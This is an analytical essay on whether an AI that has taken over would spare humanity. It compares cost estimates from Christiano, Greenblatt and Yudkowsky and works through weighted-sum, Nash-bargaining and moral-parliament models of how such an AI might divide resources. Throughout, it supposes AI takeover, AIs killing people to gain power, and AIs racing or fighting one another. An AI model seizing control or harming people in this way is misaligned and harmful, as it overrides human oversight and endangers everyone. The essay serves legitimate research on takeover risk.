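Paul Christiano replied in a comment that Soares should talk about quantities. He guessed that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. The main drawback of sparing people is delay, because the fastest possible industrial growth would wreck the human habitat. He estimated the delay at closer to a month than a year, and said that people who share MIRI's view of how fast AI will advance should estimate days or hours. Another participant responded to the worry about rivals by saying that several superintelligent guards for every human would use little energy compared with what people need to stay alive.

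When human survival would take so small a share of an AI's resources, Christiano argued, even tiny preferences for or against it matter more than the resources at stake. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year. Most societies would pay far more than that to protect the environment, to help aliens or to respect gods they are fairly sure don't exist. Since preferences seem to form messily, he saw no good reason to be confident that an AI would care less about the civilization that made it.

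Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research reached similar figures in 2025. He estimated that keeping people physically alive would probably delay industrial expansion by less than a month, which would reduce the resources the AIs eventually have by well under a billionth. Preserving Earth's environment would take more resources than keeping people alive in shelters, but probably still less than a billionth. Keeping people only as uploads (digital copies of their minds) might take about a trillionth.

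He also listed conditions under which a very small motivation would fail:

- The AI is impatient. If it counts a year's delay as a 10% loss, a month costs it about 0.9% instead of a billionth. A weight of 0.01 is then barely enough and a weight of 0.005 is not.
- Several AIs are in an industrial race that they cannot agree to slow down. The resources lost to a delay then go to a competitor, and even a short delay can cost one of them a large part of its share. Christiano thought conflict between AIs was the most likely reason for people to die after a takeover.
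- The AI never gets around to it. People and organizations hardly ever act on extremely small and cheap priorities unrelated to the rest of what they do. An exact maximizer wouldn't have this failing, so the weighted-sum model is too optimistic here if real AIs do have it.

Greenblatt guessed that an AI that had taken over would have perhaps an 85% chance of being at least slightly motivated to keep people alive, and about a 70% chance of being motivated enough to do so. This includes motivation from outside the AI's own values, such as compensation from other civilizations that care about humans. He still put the chance of human extinction at about 25% if an AI took over, partly because it might kill people to win power, and sparing them at that stage could require it to give up much more.

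Yudkowsky's essay appears to say the opposite, but he estimates that sparing Earth would take just as small a share of the AI's resources. Seen from the Sun, Earth covers about 4.5 × 10^−10 of the sky. An AI that built a shell around the Sun to collect its energy would therefore lose that fraction of the energy by leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, then worth $170 billion, for $77, which Arnault could afford but would still refuse to give.

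He was arguing against a claim popular among enthusiasts for rapid AI progress, that the solar system is so big that a superintelligence would leave Earth alone. When critics pointed out that rich people do give money away, he answered that Arnault could certainly spend $77 on an expensive cookie "if he wanted to", but that their objection depended almost entirely on that condition. Random generosity would not help either, because Arnault would run out of money before he had paid for three billion things at $77 each, and there are far more possible things than that.

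In a weighted-sum model, Yudkowsky's AI gives human welfare a weight of zero, so it would not give up any resources for it, however little was needed. If the AI had a satiable preference for keeping Earth sunlit, any weight above about 4.5 × 10^−10 would be enough, at least if it otherwise cared only about the solar energy it collected. Yudkowsky accepts that a superintelligence that wanted to keep people alive could do so with a fraction of the sunlight that falls on Earth, but he denies that anyone knows how to make it want to.

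Christiano and Greenblatt's argument requires both a positive weight on human welfare and a large gain in the human-welfare score from the first billionth of resources spent on people. The second condition holds if the human-welfare term is satiable, or if both it and the dominant term are logarithmic. In the logarithmic case, a weight of one in a million brings a share of one in a million, a thousand times the billionth that people need. At g = 0.5 for both values, the same weight brings only a trillionth, which on Greenblatt's estimate might be enough to support uploads but not living bodies. If both values are linear, it brings nothing, however little people need.

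Christiano's examples of human generosity support him on this point, because people spread small sums over many things they hardly care about, which a linear maximizer would never do. Yudkowsky's argument requires at least one open-ended goal in the dominant term, because otherwise the AI might have sunlight left over after meeting its other goals. The argument doesn't require the human-welfare term to have any particular shape, since he expects the AI to have no such term.

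Small hostile preferences can also be satisfied when doing so takes few resources. One critic asked Christiano why an AI that gives a trillionth of its weight to kindness toward weak creatures would not give another trillionth to enjoying its enemies' suffering or having arbitrary power over others. Christiano agreed that an AI might have preferences about people that conflict with what those people want, but thought that training gives spite much less of an advantage than human evolution did. The critic suggested that AIs might still learn spite from competing against each other in training, or from developers' attempts to teach them a sense of justice.

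## Nash bargaining among values and the proportional share

A weighted-sum maximizer provides for people only under favorable conditions. Bargaining models seem to provide for them more reliably by giving every participating value a share, even if marginal returns are constant and every atom has a competing use. But the size of that share, and whether it exists at all, depends on assumptions that brief statements of the result leave out.

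### Nash's problem and his answer

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two parties, such as an employer and a labour union, who can both gain by cooperating but have to choose among several ways of doing it. He assumed that both are highly rational, know each other's preferences fully and bargain equally well, and that neither can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. A solution, in his sense, specifies how much each should expect from the situation.

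Nash set the zero of each person's utility at the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if they reach no agreement. The units remained arbitrary. He then asked what conditions a reasonable solution should meet. Anbarci and Sun (2012), in *Asymmetric Nash Bargaining Solutions*, list four:

- Efficiency: the parties don't settle on an outcome if another one would be better for both.
- Symmetry: if the situation looks the same from both sides, both get the same score.
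- Scale invariance: changing the zero or the unit of one party's utility doesn't change which outcome they choose.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if they would choose an outcome from a large set, they still choose it after some of the other options disappear.

Only one rule meets all four conditions. It picks the outcome with the largest product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point, and economists call that outcome the Nash bargaining solution.

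The proof starts from the outcome with the largest product of gains, with units chosen so that both gains equal 1. No available outcome can then have gains that add up to more than 2. If one did, the parties could agree on a lottery that gave it a small probability and (1, 1) the rest, and the product of their expected gains would exceed 1. The available outcomes therefore fit inside a larger, symmetrical set bounded by the line where the gains add up to 2. In this larger set, (1, 1) is the only outcome that is both efficient and symmetrical, so the parties would choose it. They would not have chosen any of the added outcomes, so removing those leaves (1, 1) as the solution to the real problem.

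One of Nash's examples shows how maximizing the product of two people's gains differs from maximizing the sum. Bill and Jack own nine objects between them and have no money. Bill's possessions are worth 12 to him, and Jack's are worth 6 to Jack. To maximize the product, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and 1 to Jack, so the sum would be higher if Bill kept it. But the gains would then be 14 and 4, for a product of only 56.

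A sum-maximizer could treat Jack much worse than that. The whip, the bat and the hat are worth 2 to each man, so the sum is the same whoever has them. Jack might therefore end up with only the book, which is worth 4 to him, less than what he owned at the start. If all of Jack's utilities were a hundredth as large, a sum-maximizer would give everything to Bill, but the trade that maximizes the product would stay the same.

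The last of the four axioms rules out the problem with variance scaling, where removing plans the AI had not chosen changed its choice.

### From an equal split to a proportional one

In the opening example, if neither value gets anything without an agreement, their gains are x and 1 − x. The product x(1 − x) is largest at x = 0.5, so Nash's solution gives people half of everything.

The weight of 0.01 does not affect this result. Multiplying the human-welfare score by 0.01 changes the product to 0.01x(1 − x), which is still largest at x = 0.5. Because of this scale invariance, if caring less about a value only means giving it smaller scores, Nash bargaining does not divide resources in proportion to how much the AI cares about each value, although people often assume it does.

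The economist Rasmusen offers an intuition for the equal split. In his model, a party that bargains harder gets a larger share but makes a breakdown more likely. The party with the larger share has more to lose from a breakdown, so it has less reason to bargain hard.

Proportional shares require a different rule, one that drops the symmetry axiom. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed such rules in 1972, and Kalai (1977), in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*, described all the solutions that satisfy Nash's other axioms. The useful ones raise each party's gain to a power before multiplying. That exponent is the party's bargaining power. If the AI's weights serve as exponents, it maximizes:

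x^0.01 (1 − x)^0.99

The logarithm of this product peaks at the same point and is easier to work with:

0.01 ln x + 0.99 ln(1 − x)

A small increase in x raises the first part at a rate of 0.01/x and lowers the second at a rate of 0.99/(1 − x). The two rates are equal when 0.01(1 − x) = 0.99x, so x = 0.01. For any two weights that add up to 1, the same steps give x = w_h, so the share equals the weight.

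The efficiencies that caused the sudden switch in the weighted sum have no effect here. With k_h and k_o included, the product is:

(k_h x)^0.01 (k_o (1 − x))^0.99 = k_h^0.01 k_o^0.99 × x^0.01 (1 − x)^0.99

The first two factors on the right do not contain x, so they scale the product without changing the x that maximizes it. If human welfare takes ten times as many resources to provide, people are worse off, but they still get 0.01 of the unit. Under the weighted sum, a fall in k_h from 100 to 98 left them with nothing.

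The bargaining rule also gives people less when resources benefit them far more than they benefit the dominant term. If a unit of resources does 1,000 times as much for human welfare as for the dominant term, a weighted-sum maximizer gives people the whole unit, while the bargaining rule still gives them a hundredth.

Anbarci and Sun compare the weighted Nash solution with a lottery that makes one party dictator, with chances equal to the parties' bargaining power. Under the solution, neither party's score is ever lower than its expected score in the lottery. They prove that no other rule both guarantees this and satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives. Unlike a weighted sum, the solution therefore guarantees a human-welfare term with a bargaining power of 0.01 at least 1% of the most it could gain, whatever the shape of the frontier, as long as lotteries between outcomes are possible.

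However, people might receive a chance at the resources instead of a guaranteed share. Nash pointed out that a fair bargain may be an agreement to let chance decide who gains. With constant returns, a 1% chance of the whole unit has the same expected human-welfare score as a certain 0.01 of it, and the dominant term's expected score is also the same. The rule therefore ranks giving people a hundredth of the universe equally with a draw that has a 99% chance of leaving them nothing.

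### How many parties, and how strong?

The equal split was between two parties. If there are ten, one of them representing human welfare, and each has its own use for resources, the symmetric solution maximizes the product of their shares, which add up to 1, so each party gets a tenth.

If the dominant term is counted as nine values instead of one, people's share falls from a half to a tenth, even though the AI's concern for them hasn't changed. If it is counted as 999 values, their share is a thousandth. The count can also favour people. If health, freedom and friendship are three separate parties and there are nine others, people get three twelfths instead of a tenth. It is hard to say what the right count would be, or whether liking spiral galaxies and liking elliptical ones are two values or one.

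Kalai proved that the solutions satisfying all of Nash's axioms except symmetry are precisely the ones that symmetric bargaining produces when the parties are replicated. Unequal bargaining power can therefore come from having more copies of one party than another. For example, if one party represents human welfare and 99 identical parties represent the dominant term, the Nash product is x(1 − x)^99, where x is the share for human welfare. It is largest at x = 0.01, the same as with two parties whose powers are 0.01 and 0.99.

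Explicit bargaining power removes the problem of counting, as long as a value that splits in two also splits its power. A human-welfare term with a power of 0.01 can become two terms with 0.005 each, and people still get a share of 0.01. But something has to set the power. Anbarci and Sun report several models in which it comes from the way the negotiation works.

In one family of bargaining models, a randomly chosen party makes a proposal each round. If the others reject it, there is some risk that negotiations end for good. As that risk approaches zero, the outcome approaches the weighted Nash solution, where each party's bargaining power is its probability of proposing. A human-welfare term would have a bargaining power of 0.01 if it shaped one in a hundred of the plans the AI considered.

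In another model, the parties take turns making offers, and a more patient party has more power. When two parties exchange offers quickly, each one's bargaining power is inversely proportional to its discount rate, the rate at which a gain loses value through delay. A human-welfare term with a discount rate 99 times that of the dominant term would have a bargaining power of 0.01. Impatience in the dominant term would therefore help people in a bargain, whereas Greenblatt listed an AI's impatience among the reasons it might not spare them.

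Neither mechanism refers to how strongly the AI cares about a value. An AI could care very little about people and still often consider plans that help them, or care a good deal and rarely consider them. The third premise of the hopeful argument, that each value gets a share in line with its weight, requires bargaining power to match weight. Nash's theory gives a rule for dividing resources once bargaining power is set, but no reason to expect bargaining power to match weight.

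### The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution

Nash's axioms have reasonable alternatives. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proved that a different set of four axioms also leads to a unique solution for two parties. They replaced independence of irrelevant alternatives with a monotonicity condition, which requires, roughly, that a party not lose when the available outcomes improve in its favour. Their solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain.

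In the opening example, each value could gain at most 1, so Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution requires x = 1 − x and gives people half, as Nash's does. The two solutions differ if people can use only half the unit. Nash's still gives them that half, because the limit removes only options the parties would not have chosen. Kalai and Smorodinsky's requires x/0.5 = 1 − x, so people get a third of the unit and each value reaches two thirds of its maximum.

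*On the Non-Symmetric Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions* covers weighted versions of both solutions. The simplest way to weight the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is to make the fractions proportional to the weights. With weights of 0.01 and 0.99, x/(1 − x) must equal 1/99, so people again get 0.01.

That agreement is misleading. Suppose the human-welfare term is satiable and people's needs take one billionth of all resources. The weighted Nash solution gives people more until their share equals their weight or their needs are met, whichever comes first, so at a weight of 0.01 they get all they need. The weighted Kalai–Smorodinsky solution holds the human-welfare score to about a ninety-ninth of the dominant term's, so people get about 1% of what they need. Providing the rest would take less than a billionth of the dominant term's resources.

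A weighted sum also meets people's needs in full at this weight. It differs from the weighted Nash solution only if the weight is below about a billionth. At half a billionth, Nash bargaining provides half of what people need, and the weighted sum provides nothing. The choice between the two rules hardly matters to someone who expects the human-welfare term to be satiable and people's needs to be this small, but it matters a great deal if the term keeps rising with every additional star.

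Engineers have applied these formulas to conflicts within a single system. In *Direct-Conflict Resolution in Intent-Driven Autonomous Networks*, Cinemre, Mehmood and colleagues (2024) simulated a mobile phone network after an earthquake. Restoring coverage to areas that had lost it and increasing capacity around the centre coordinating the relief effort required opposite changes to the tilt of the antennas. They compared Nash's solution, its weighted version, Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution and a rule based on entropy, and found that each gave a different tilt. Kalai and Smorodinsky's was the most equitable on an index of how evenly an allocation is spread. The software calculates the tilt from a formula, without any negotiation, and the operator can give more weight to emergency calls.

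### The product as a sum of logarithms

The two models agreed when both scores were logarithmic, because the weighted Nash solution also maximizes this sum:

w_h ln(human welfare's gain) + w_o ln(the dominant term's gain)

Someone who saw only the resulting shares, 0.01 and 0.99, could not tell whether an AI had bargained internally or added up logarithmic scores. The contrast between the two models in the opening example therefore depends as much on the curvature of the scores as on the procedure.

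Bargaining applies the curvature of a logarithm on top of any that the scores already have. Suppose the human-welfare score is x^a and the dominant term's is (1 − x)^b, where a and b are positive numbers no greater than 1 and a smaller number means faster diminishing returns. Each exponent comes out in front of its logarithm, and people's share is:

x = a w_h / (a w_h + b w_o)

The share equals the weight only if a and b are equal. If the human-welfare score rises with the square root of resources and the dominant term's score rises linearly, a is 0.5, b is 1, and people get a share of about 0.005. If only the dominant term has the square root, they get about 0.02. Under a weighted sum, a square root in the human-welfare term has the opposite effect, raising people's share from 0 to 0.000025. Diminishing returns weaken a bargainer because the first part of what it could get brings most of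 the benefit, so it has little to gain by holding out for the rest.

Even so, 0.005 is 200 times what people get under the weighted sum with the same scores. The gap widens as the AI gains resources, because people get a fixed amount under the weighted sum but would get a fixed fraction of the total under the bargaining rule. That fraction stays the same because a change in total resources only multiplies the product by a constant.

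The two models also treat risk differently. Nash's rule multiplies the parties' expected scores. A coin toss that gives one value everything and the other nothing has an expected score of 0.5 for each, so the rule ranks it equal to an even split. An AI that averages logarithms would refuse the toss however much the winning value stood to gain, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. There is a separate dispute about whether a rational agent can treat gambles as Nash's rule does.

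### If the values fail to agree

All the shares so far assume that both values get nothing without an agreement. If they would instead score d_h and d_o, the AI maximizes:

(x − d_h)^w_h (1 − x − d_o)^w_o

Agreement adds 1 − d_h − d_o to the two scores taken together. The weights divide this surplus just as they divided the whole unit before:

x = d_h + w_h (1 − d_h − d_o)

The table applies the formula to four accounts of what happens without an agreement.

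| Without an agreement | d_h | d_o | Share with a power of 0.01 | Share with equal power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI does nothing | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| A lottery by weight picks one value to decide | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| The AI carries on as it is | 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.009 | 0.40 |
| The strongest value decides | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The second and fourth rows have no surplus, so the formula returns the disagreement point regardless of bargaining power. Nash's theory does not strictly cover these rows, because he considered only situations in which both parties could gain.

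The lottery is the most robust basis for a proportional share. It gives a share of 0.01 without any assumption about bargaining power, as long as the weights set the odds. If the frontier bulges outward, a compromise can be better for both values than the lottery.

Paralysis, in the first row, gives every value a veto. A human-welfare value that accounts for one hundredth of the AI's motivation could stop the AI from using any of the universe until that value agreed to the division. It is hard to see why such a weak value would have that power, particularly in an AI that developers had trained to get things done.

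Bargaining can be worse for people than a weighted sum if the dominant term would get its full maximum without an agreement. A weighted-sum maximizer chose the plan that gave the dominant term 99.5% of its maximum and human welfare a score of 0.8. No bargain can include that plan, because it would leave the dominant term half a percent worse off than having no agreement, so people get only what takes nothing from the dominant term.

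Which row describes an actual AI depends on what pushes its values to settle. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) compares bargainers who dislike delay with bargainers who fear that talks will break down. The outcome approaches Nash's solution as either pressure becomes very small, but the appropriate disagreement point is what the parties have while negotiating in the first case, and what they would be left with if talks broke down in the second.

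If delay is the pressure, the third row fits best, because an AI that has not yet settled its values presumably keeps acting from habit. A breakdown is harder to picture within one mind, but an outside event, such as a rival AI being about to act, might force a decision. The result would then depend on which value controlled behaviour at that moment. A dominant term with 99% of the AI's motivation would probably be in control.

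Henkel (2021), in *Multiself Bargaining*, models a person as two selves that differ only in how they value the future and that choose an action by Nash bargaining. If they do not agree, they enter a contest in which more effort raises the chance of winning, and the winner chooses the action. The expected result of this contest is the disagreement point for the bargaining. Henkel shows that the model can reproduce some well-documented departures from standard rational choice, including impatience that declines as the choice moves further into the future.

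The opening example fits this scheme if the dominant term's effort is 99 times as effective and each value counts effort as a loss of score. In the simplest contest, a side's chance of winning is its share of the total effective effort. Each value would then exert 0.0099 of effort, and the human-welfare term would win 1% of the time. After subtracting effort, the contest is worth 0.0001 to the human-welfare term and 0.9801 to the dominant term. An agreement saves both sides' effort, which creates a surplus of 0.0198. With equal bargaining power, the human-welfare term gets half the surplus plus its 0.0001, or exactly 0.01. If its bargaining power is also 0.01, it gets only about 0.0003, because its small weight counts against it in both the contest and the bargain.

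The disagreement point could also change as the bargain proceeds. Sákovics and a co-author assume that an agreement reflects how open conflict between the parties would end. In their model, each set of possible outcomes has its own disagreement point, and the final agreement can be seen as the limit of a series of partial agreements. A human-welfare term that would lose an all-out conflict over the whole universe might do better or worse in a conflict over Earth alone.

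### Threats

Nash's 1950 theory excludes threats by assuming that neither side can harm the other without its consent. He dropped that restriction in Nash (1953), *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, which extends the theory to situations where threats matter. With the weights of the opening example, the formula for people's share can be rewritten to show why this could be dangerous for them:

x = 0.99 d_h + 0.01 (1 − d_o)

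A threat lowers people's share by 0.99 for each point it takes off human welfare's disagreement score, but raises their share by only 0.01 for each point it takes off the dominant term's score. If the AI could make people's lives worse than having no resources at all, human welfare's disagreement score could be negative. A score of about −0.01, with the dominant term's score at 0, would reduce people's share from 0.01 to nothing. If the human-welfare term could in turn lower the dominant term's disagreement score from 0 to −1, a threat a hundred times as severe, people would gain only 0.01.

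With equal bargaining power, the harm has to be greater to have the same effect. A disagreement score of −0.5 reduces people's share from 0.5 to 0.25, and −1 reduces it to 0.

It isn't clear that values within one AI could make such threats. A threat works only if the party making it would carry it out, and the AI pursues both values through the same plans and machines. An AI that merely calculates a bargain could leave threats out by adopting Nash's original restriction. But it would need some reason to do so, and if the dominant term influenced the choice of formula, that influence would favor keeping threats in.

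Trying to avoid choosing a disagreement point doesn't necessarily help. *Collective choice with endogenous reference outcome* (Vartiainen, 2007) studies bargaining problems without one. Extended versions of Nash's axioms lead to a rule that picks the solution and the reference point together to maximize the product of gains. In the opening example, the rule takes an idle universe as the reference point and gives people half. If the AI could also bring human welfare down to −1, the rule would use that outcome as the reference point instead, and people would get no resources. This happens even if nobody threatens them, because a worse reference point makes the product of gains larger.

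### Agents with several selves

Economists have already defined agents that settle internal conflicts by Nash bargaining. In *Fair and Efficient Division Among Families* (2020, first posted in 2018), Bade and Segal-Halevi studied how to divide goods among families whose members have different tastes but share everything the family receives. The published version, *Fairness for multi-self agents* (2023), applies the same mathematics to individuals with several selves.

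A family compares bundles of goods using what Bade and Segal-Halevi call an aggregator, a complete and transitive ranking that follows the members' preferences wherever they all agree. Bade and Segal-Halevi define three aggregators. A utilitarian family maximizes the sum of its members' utilities. A Rawlsian family, named after the philosopher John Rawls, maximizes the utility of its worst-off member and considers the next worst-off only to break ties. A Nash-bargaining family maximizes the product of its members' gains over an outside option, in which each family gets an equal share of all the goods.

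The three can lead to very different divisions. A couple has one unit of money to spend on a garden and a kitchen. The husband gains 3 per unit spent on the garden, the wife gains 1 per unit spent on the kitchen, and both get nothing if they can't agree. A utilitarian couple would spend everything on the garden, and a Nash-bargaining couple would spend half on each. A Rawlsian couple would spend a quarter on the garden and the rest on the kitchen, so that both gain 0.75.

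The product works as a ranking only when every member gains something. If two members are both worse off than under the outside option, multiplying their losses gives a positive number, and if one member gains nothing, the product is zero however well the others do. Bade and Segal-Halevi therefore have the Nash-bargaining family switch to the Rawlsian ranking whenever a bundle leaves some member with no gain. An AI that ranked all its possible futures by bargaining would need a similar rule, which would determine how much it counted when people got nothing.

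Bade and Segal-Halevi use these rankings to prove that fair and efficient divisions exist, but they do not claim that families or individuals bargain in this way. In their families, unlike in the AI of the opening example, every unit of a good serves all members. Their work does show that bargaining among several selves can produce one complete and transitive ranking of riskless outcomes. An agent that chose by such a ranking could compare any two of these outcomes, and its preferences would not cycle.

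An agent with several selves does not have to bargain, either. Liu, Friedman and Weidenholzer (2025), in *Allocation among multiple selves*, model a person with an impulsive sub-self, a second sub-self with different preferences and a central executive called Ego. Ego allocates resources between the two sub-selves and cares only about their payoffs. If an AI had a central planner of this kind, its values would have no vetoes and no disagreement point, and people's share would depend on how the planner weighed one payoff against another.

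## Moral parliaments and the voting rules inside them

A person who is unsure which moral theory is right faces much the same problem as an AI with conflicting values, because each has to weigh several standards in making one choice. Philosophers have proposed solving it with a weighted sum, Nash bargaining, or an imaginary parliament whose members bargain and vote. What a small delegation gets from such a parliament depends mostly on the voting rule.

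### A parliament for someone in doubt

Nick Bostrom's blog post *Moral uncertainty* (2009) describes the moral parliament, an idea from his work with Toby Ord. When a person is unsure which moral theory is right, each theory sends delegates in proportion to how probable the person thinks it is. The delegates bargain for one another's support and then vote, and the person does what the parliament decides. Bostrom's example is someone who assigns 90% probability to egoism and 10% to total utilitarianism, which tells people to maximize total happiness. The egoist delegates get their way on most issues but concede some that matter especially to the utilitarians. The person might therefore give part of their income to research on existential risks and otherwise live selfishly.

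Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, developed the model and tried it on a case about dinner. Kira can order pork pie, linguine with clams or lentil curry. She has 40% credence in a theory that counts only human welfare and requires the pie, which she would enjoy most. She has 30% credence in a theory that also counts vertebrates, but not clams, and requires the linguine, 10% in a theory that counts all animals and requires the curry, and 20% in an absolute ban on pork. Kira would order the pie if she followed her most probable theory, and the linguine if she chose the dish most likely to be permissible. Newberry and Ord expect her parliament to settle on the curry because no delegate strongly objects to it, though few rank it first.

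"The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty" recommends a rule called proportional chances voting, in which each delegate casts one vote and each option wins with a probability equal to its share of the votes. A bloc with 51% of the seats cannot ignore the other 49%, since every vote for an option it dislikes makes that option more likely. Even a large majority therefore has a reason to offer concessions before the vote. Without bargaining, the rule would be equivalent to letting one randomly chosen delegate decide.

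A lottery sometimes picks an option that almost nobody supports. To avoid this, Bostrom has the delegates bargain and vote in the belief that a lottery will decide, but the option with the most votes always wins. Newberry and Ord keep this approach.

When the weights are credences in moral theories, moral philosophers call the weighted-sum rule "maximizing expected choiceworthiness". An option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for it according to a theory. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) defend this rule in their book *Moral Uncertainty*. Newberry and Ord point out that the rule amounts to a parliament in which delegates score every option, the highest total wins, and nobody may bargain or vote strategically. An AI that maximizes a weighted sum could therefore be said to have a parliament, so calling its decision process a parliament does not by itself guarantee a minor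 value any resources.

### When the seats stand for motives

An AI that cares a little about people and a lot about other things may have no moral uncertainty. Applying the parliamentary model to it requires allocating seats by the strength of each motive instead of the probability of each moral theory.

Credences are probabilities that add up to 1, so they can be used directly as shares of seats in a moral parliament, but the strength of a motive has no standard scale. It could be measured by how often the motive decides what the AI does, or by how much of something else the AI would give up for it. A motive that gets one seat in a hundred on the first measure might get ten on the second.

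Doubt also gives a person a reason to accept the parliament's decisions. Any of the theories might be true, so giving all of them some weight is a hedge against error. An AI that wants a great many data centres and mildly wants people to live well has no such doubt, so it has nothing to hedge against. The parliament is advice for a person in doubt, but for the AI it would have to be a description of how its values actually interact, or a procedure that the AI or its developers had adopted.

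The lottery trick is also harder to carry over to an AI. Newberry and Ord admit that real delegates would see through it, at least over time, but a philosopher can stipulate that imaginary delegates don't. If an AI's values did behave like negotiators, those in the majority might learn from experience that they never lose a vote, and would then have no reason to make concessions.

### One seat in a hundred

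Suppose seats are allocated by the weights in the opening example, so that one delegate represents the human-welfare term and 99 represent the dominant term. The delegates have to divide the one unit of resources.

Under majority rule, the 99 delegates for the dominant term vote to give it everything, and people get nothing. People would get nothing even with 49 of the 100 delegates. In one respect this is harsher than a weighted sum, because a united majority wins however much is at stake for the minority, while a weighted sum gives people the whole unit if resources do them enough good.

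Under proportional chances voting without any deals, people have a 1% chance of getting everything and a 99% chance of getting nothing.

If the delegates can make deals before the lottery, they may prefer a more certain outcome. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, give an example in which giraffes are trapped in one flooding mineshaft and canaries in another. Two equally probable theories disagree about how much a canary counts. Saving the canaries scores 20 on the first theory and 5 on the second, while saving the giraffes scores 10 on both. A coin toss has an expected score of 15 on the first theory and 7.5 on the second. A compromise that saves some of each scores 16 and 8, so both theories' delegates would prefer it to the coin toss.

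With constant returns, the AI's delegates cannot make both sides better off by replacing the lottery with a guaranteed division of resources. Guaranteeing one side a share of 0.01 is worth exactly as much to each side as the lottery, and any other division makes one side worse off.

A nearly satiable human-welfare term changes this. Suppose its score reaches 0.99 when people receive the first billionth of the unit, then rises linearly to 1 as they receive the rest. The lottery has an expected score of 0.01 for human welfare and 0.99 for the dominant term. Replacing it with a guaranteed billionth for people raises the human-welfare score from 0.01 to 0.99 and the dominant term's from 0.99 to 0.999999999. The Nash bargaining solution, with the lottery as its disagreement point, gives people this billionth whether bargaining power is equal or proportional to the seats.

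The small remaining appetite for resources matters because, if the term were completely satiable, its delegate would have no use for the rest of the unit after winning the lottery. If that delegate would leave the rest idle, the dominant term's delegate would still have reason to bargain. But if the first delegate would give the rest to the dominant term for nothing, the dominant term's expected loss in the lottery would be only a hundredth of a billionth of the unit. A guarantee would take a hundred times as much from the dominant term, so its delegate would refuse.

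Ordinary diminishing returns also make a deal possible, but with a guaranteed share below 0.01. If the human-welfare score is the square root of people's share, a guaranteed share of 0.0001 gives the same expected score as a 1% chance of everything. Both sides gain from any guarantee between 0.0001 and 0.01. Weighted Nash bargaining gives people about 0.00019, and equal bargaining power gives them about 0.0037.

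| Rule | Both terms have constant returns | Human-welfare term is nearly satiable |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Nothing | Nothing |
| Lottery without deals | 1% chance of everything | 1% chance of everything |
| Lottery with deals | 1% chance of everything, or a certain 0.01 | A certain billionth |
| Deals in expectation of a lottery, then the most votes win | Nothing, unless the delegates happen to choose the split | A certain billionth |

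The last row is the rule Bostrom, Newberry and Ord propose. With constant returns, the 99 delegates gain nothing from a deal and may as well vote for their own favourite, which then has the most votes. The trick removes people's 1% chance and gives them nothing in return. A small delegation is safe under this rule only if there is a compromise that the larger one strictly prefers to the lottery.

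### Trading votes across issues

Bostrom expected weak theories to do well by conceding some issues in return for others. Trading across issues can help even when a single vote on the whole unit would leave nothing to trade.

Suppose the AI's parliament faces 100 separate decisions that matter equally to the dominant term's delegate. One is about what happens to Earth, which matters immensely to the human-welfare delegate, who cares only slightly about the other 99. Without trades, the human-welfare delegate has a 1% chance of winning each decision, and the dominant delegate has a 99% chance. If the human-welfare delegate promises to vote with the majority on the other 99 in exchange for Earth, the dominant delegate gains an expected 99 × 0.01, or 0.99 of a decision. The dominant delegate gives up a 99% chance of winning the Earth decision, which is also worth 0.99 of a decision. The dominant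 delegate therefore breaks even, and people are certain to keep Earth.

With 1,000 decisions, the same exchange leaves the dominant term about nine decisions better off. With only ten, the human-welfare delegate can offer just its 1% chance on each of the other nine, or 0.09 of a decision in total, which is enough to raise people's chance of keeping Earth from 1% to 10%. If Earth counts ten times as much as any other decision in the dominant term, the delegate has to trade away its chance on 990 other decisions to secure Earth.

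Majority rule gives a united bloc of 99 delegates no reason to trade, since it wins every vote anyway. If the dominant term is instead two rival values with 50 delegates each, the single human-welfare delegate has the deciding vote whenever the two blocs disagree, and can offer it to either side in exchange for Earth. But if one delegate moves from one bloc to the other, the larger bloc has 51 of the 101 seats and no longer needs the human-welfare delegate's vote.

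Deals also have to be binding, because proportional chances voting invites free-riding, as Moore and colleagues note. For example, two minorities might each have 30% of the votes and score their own favourite at 1, a shared compromise at 0.8 and everything else at 0. If both vote for the compromise, each has an expected score of 0.48, compared with 0.3 if both vote for their favourites. But if only one of them switches to its favourite, its expected score rises to 0.54, so each has a reason to break the deal.

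- If each votes for its favourite, each has an expected score of 0.3.
- If both vote for the compromise, each has 0.48.
- If one breaks the deal while the other keeps it, the one that breaks it has 0.54 and the other has 0.24.

Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, so without enforcement they end up with 0.3. An AI's values would need some way to enforce their agreements, which Turner's values handshake assumes they have.

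People face a hard choice about how many decisions to put before the parliament at once. Newberry and Ord warn that if it decides each question separately, the delegates can end up with a combined result that they all like less than another available one. Deciding everything in one session would prevent this, but nobody can think through all the choices of a lifetime.

Separate votes can also produce cyclic preferences. Suppose three theories each have a third of the seats. One ranks A over B over C, another ranks B over C over A, and the last ranks C over A over B. Two thirds of the delegates then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Newberry and Ord call this a major theoretical defect, but they also think accepting it is almost necessary to keep a theory with tiny credence and huge stakes from dominating the decisions.

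### Bargaining without the vote

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, make the parliament precise by replacing the vote with a weighted Nash bargain between moral theories. Each theory's bargaining power is the person's credence in it. The method doesn't need a common scale for the theories' scores, as maximizing expected choiceworthiness does, and splitting a theory in two doesn't change the result.

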